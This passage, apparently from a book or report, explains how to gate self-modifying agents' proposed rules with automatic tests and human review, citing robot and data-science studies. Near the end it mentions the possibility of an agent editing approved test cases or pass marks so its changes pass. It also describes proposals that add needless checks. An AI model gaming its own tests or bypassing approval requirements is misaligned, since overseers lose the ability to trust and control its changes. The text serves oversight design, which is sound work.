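The researchers tried a related test, also based on confidence limits, on data science programming problems. Three methods of generating changes to an agent produced 96 results each, or 288 in total. The target was an *L* of at least 0.05 and a *D* of at most 0.50, which is too loose to guarantee an overall gain in most cases. When the researchers later reran the agents on separate tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the target. The original test, which used 48 tasks for each group of changes, had approved only two.

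One of the rejected changes improved the agent's average score by at least 5.6 percentage points on the later tasks, with 95% confidence. Its estimated *L* in the original test was 0.146, well above the target, but the test had so few tasks that the true value could have been as low as 0.038. Strict tests with little data therefore reject good changes as well as bad ones, as Lin and colleagues also found when checking written skills.

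### When no proposed rule passes

A bad rule can do more damage when an agent controls a robot. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenETA, in which a language model directs a robot by calling one tool at a time. After a task, the model can propose new written guidance for the whole task, instructions from a successful run, or a small change to one stage. It is not allowed to rewrite the tools, the controllers or the safety rules, and its proposals must not store fixed positions or skip a required check.

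The runtime promotes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

1. The proposal respects the fixed rules for tools and safety.
2. A reviewer that did not take part in writing the proposal accepts it.
3. The robot succeeds at the original task when it follows the proposal.
4. On other tasks, the robot does better with the proposal than without it, and has no new safety problems.

In five small studies with a simulated robot arm, no proposal passed all four checks. The largest difference came from instructions based on successful runs. The robot completed 4 of 30 trials without them and 1 of 30 with them. If the instructions had no effect, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about 18% of the time. In another study, the robot failed all 30 trials both with and without new guidance.

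These results show that the gate can keep unproven rules out, but they don't show that it can identify good ones. When the robot nearly always fails, there are hardly any successes for the test to protect, and a useful rule has little chance of showing a benefit. Most of the proposals added another visual check or a recovery step, which used up time without fixing the cause of the failure. A person reading the proposals might have noticed this before 60 simulated trials showed it.

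### What a test cannot decide

Automatic tests apply the same standard to the hundredth proposal as to the first, and they can rerun old cases that a reviewer wouldn't remember. But someone has to choose the goal and the cases, and a test with the wrong goal will keep approving the wrong rules.

When a user's preference has changed, a gate that tests changes against past successes can protect an outdated rule. In the running example, the user accepted 45 long drafts before the bad run. If the gate treats all 45 as successes to protect, a rule that shortens drafts will seem to do great harm, even though the user no longer wants long ones. Discarding all the old cases would also be a mistake, because the auditor still needs long reports. A person has to decide which past successes still count.

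Passing a test doesn't give an agent authority to make a change either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that success in one situation is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to use it more widely. For example, the approval requirement for database migrations still applies after a test succeeds.

People have the opposite strengths to automatic tests. A user can explain that the reports are now for a different reader, and a manager can notice that a refund procedure satisfies customers by giving away too much money. Neither is likely to find the one case in 50 that a new rule breaks. The permission data also suggest that reviewers' attention will fade if most of the proposals they see are fine.

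### Which conflicts suit which check?

The choice depends on whether a program can measure success, whether enough representative cases exist, and whether the change needs someone's permission.

| Conflict | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A saved command stops working after a software update | Test | The replacement either works or fails, and the agent can try it on a copy |
| A calendar procedure works for moving events but not for cancelling them | Test | Past requests provide cases inside and outside the right scope |
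| A user starts to reject long reports | Person: the user | The user knows the reason, and a program cannot judge the result |
| A rule for an annual tax return seems out of date | Person: someone who knows the current tax rules | The assistant has too few cases for a test |
| An approval requirement seems unnecessary | Person: whoever has authority over the rule | Good results do not give permission |
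| A faster refund procedure gets better ratings | Test, then person | A test can check the calculations; a manager has to decide whether the refunds are too generous |
| A team wants to share one user's coding procedure | Test, then person | A test can find broken projects; the team has to agree on the wider scope |
| A document gives new bank details for a supplier | Check of provenance, then person | A payment to the wrong account can look like a success |

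An automatic test is enough to approve a change if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. The saved command in the first row meets both conditions unless it also deletes files.

### Putting the test before the person

When a change needs both kinds of check, the test should usually come first because it saves the reviewer's time. The agents in the Self-Healing Harness experiment proposed an average of 144 rules per run. At five minutes each, a person would need 12 hours to review them. Reviewing only the rules that passed the harness's gate would have taken about six and a half hours. In the run with 380 proposals, the gate accepted 27%. At that rate, reviewing the accepted rules from an average run would take just over three hours.

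The drawback is that the reviewer will see few bad proposals. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are harmful, and the test stops 16 of these along with 8 good ones. The reviewer then sees 76 proposals, of which only 4 are harmful. Someone who finds nothing wrong with about 19 out of 20 proposals may soon start to approve them all, especially if each one is labeled "passed".

The reviewer should therefore check something that the test has not. Asking the manager whether the refund procedure calculates the right amounts would waste time, because the test has already checked that. The proposal should show which customers would get more money than before, so that the manager can say whether the company wants that. It should also list the cases in which the test result was close to the limit, and what the test did not measure.

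In the running example, the user could first decide that reports for managers should be shorter but must keep the sales table and any warnings. The assistant could then write two-page versions of the 20 earlier reports for managers and use a program to check that each contains the table. If three versions lacked it, the assistant would have to fix them before asking for approval. The program could not reliably tell whether every warning was still clear, so the user would read a few of the versions, including those the assistant had shortened most.

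A person can also approve the test once instead of approving every change, as in the plans for medical devices described earlier. Human review seems to work best on a plan like this, with a clear goal and limits. The agent must not be able to edit the approved test cases or pass marks, or it could pass by making the test easier.

The two checks will sometimes disagree. If a proposal passes the test but the reviewer rejects it, the old rule stays, and the reviewer's reason can often become a new test case. For example, if a manager rejects a refund procedure because it pays for damaged items twice, a program can check for double payment from then on. If a proposal fails the test but the reviewer wants it, the reviewer should see the cases that failed. If those cases are out of date, someone with authority over the rule can remove them and record why. If they still matter, the reviewer may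 have missed a real problem, and the change should wait until the agent has fixed it.
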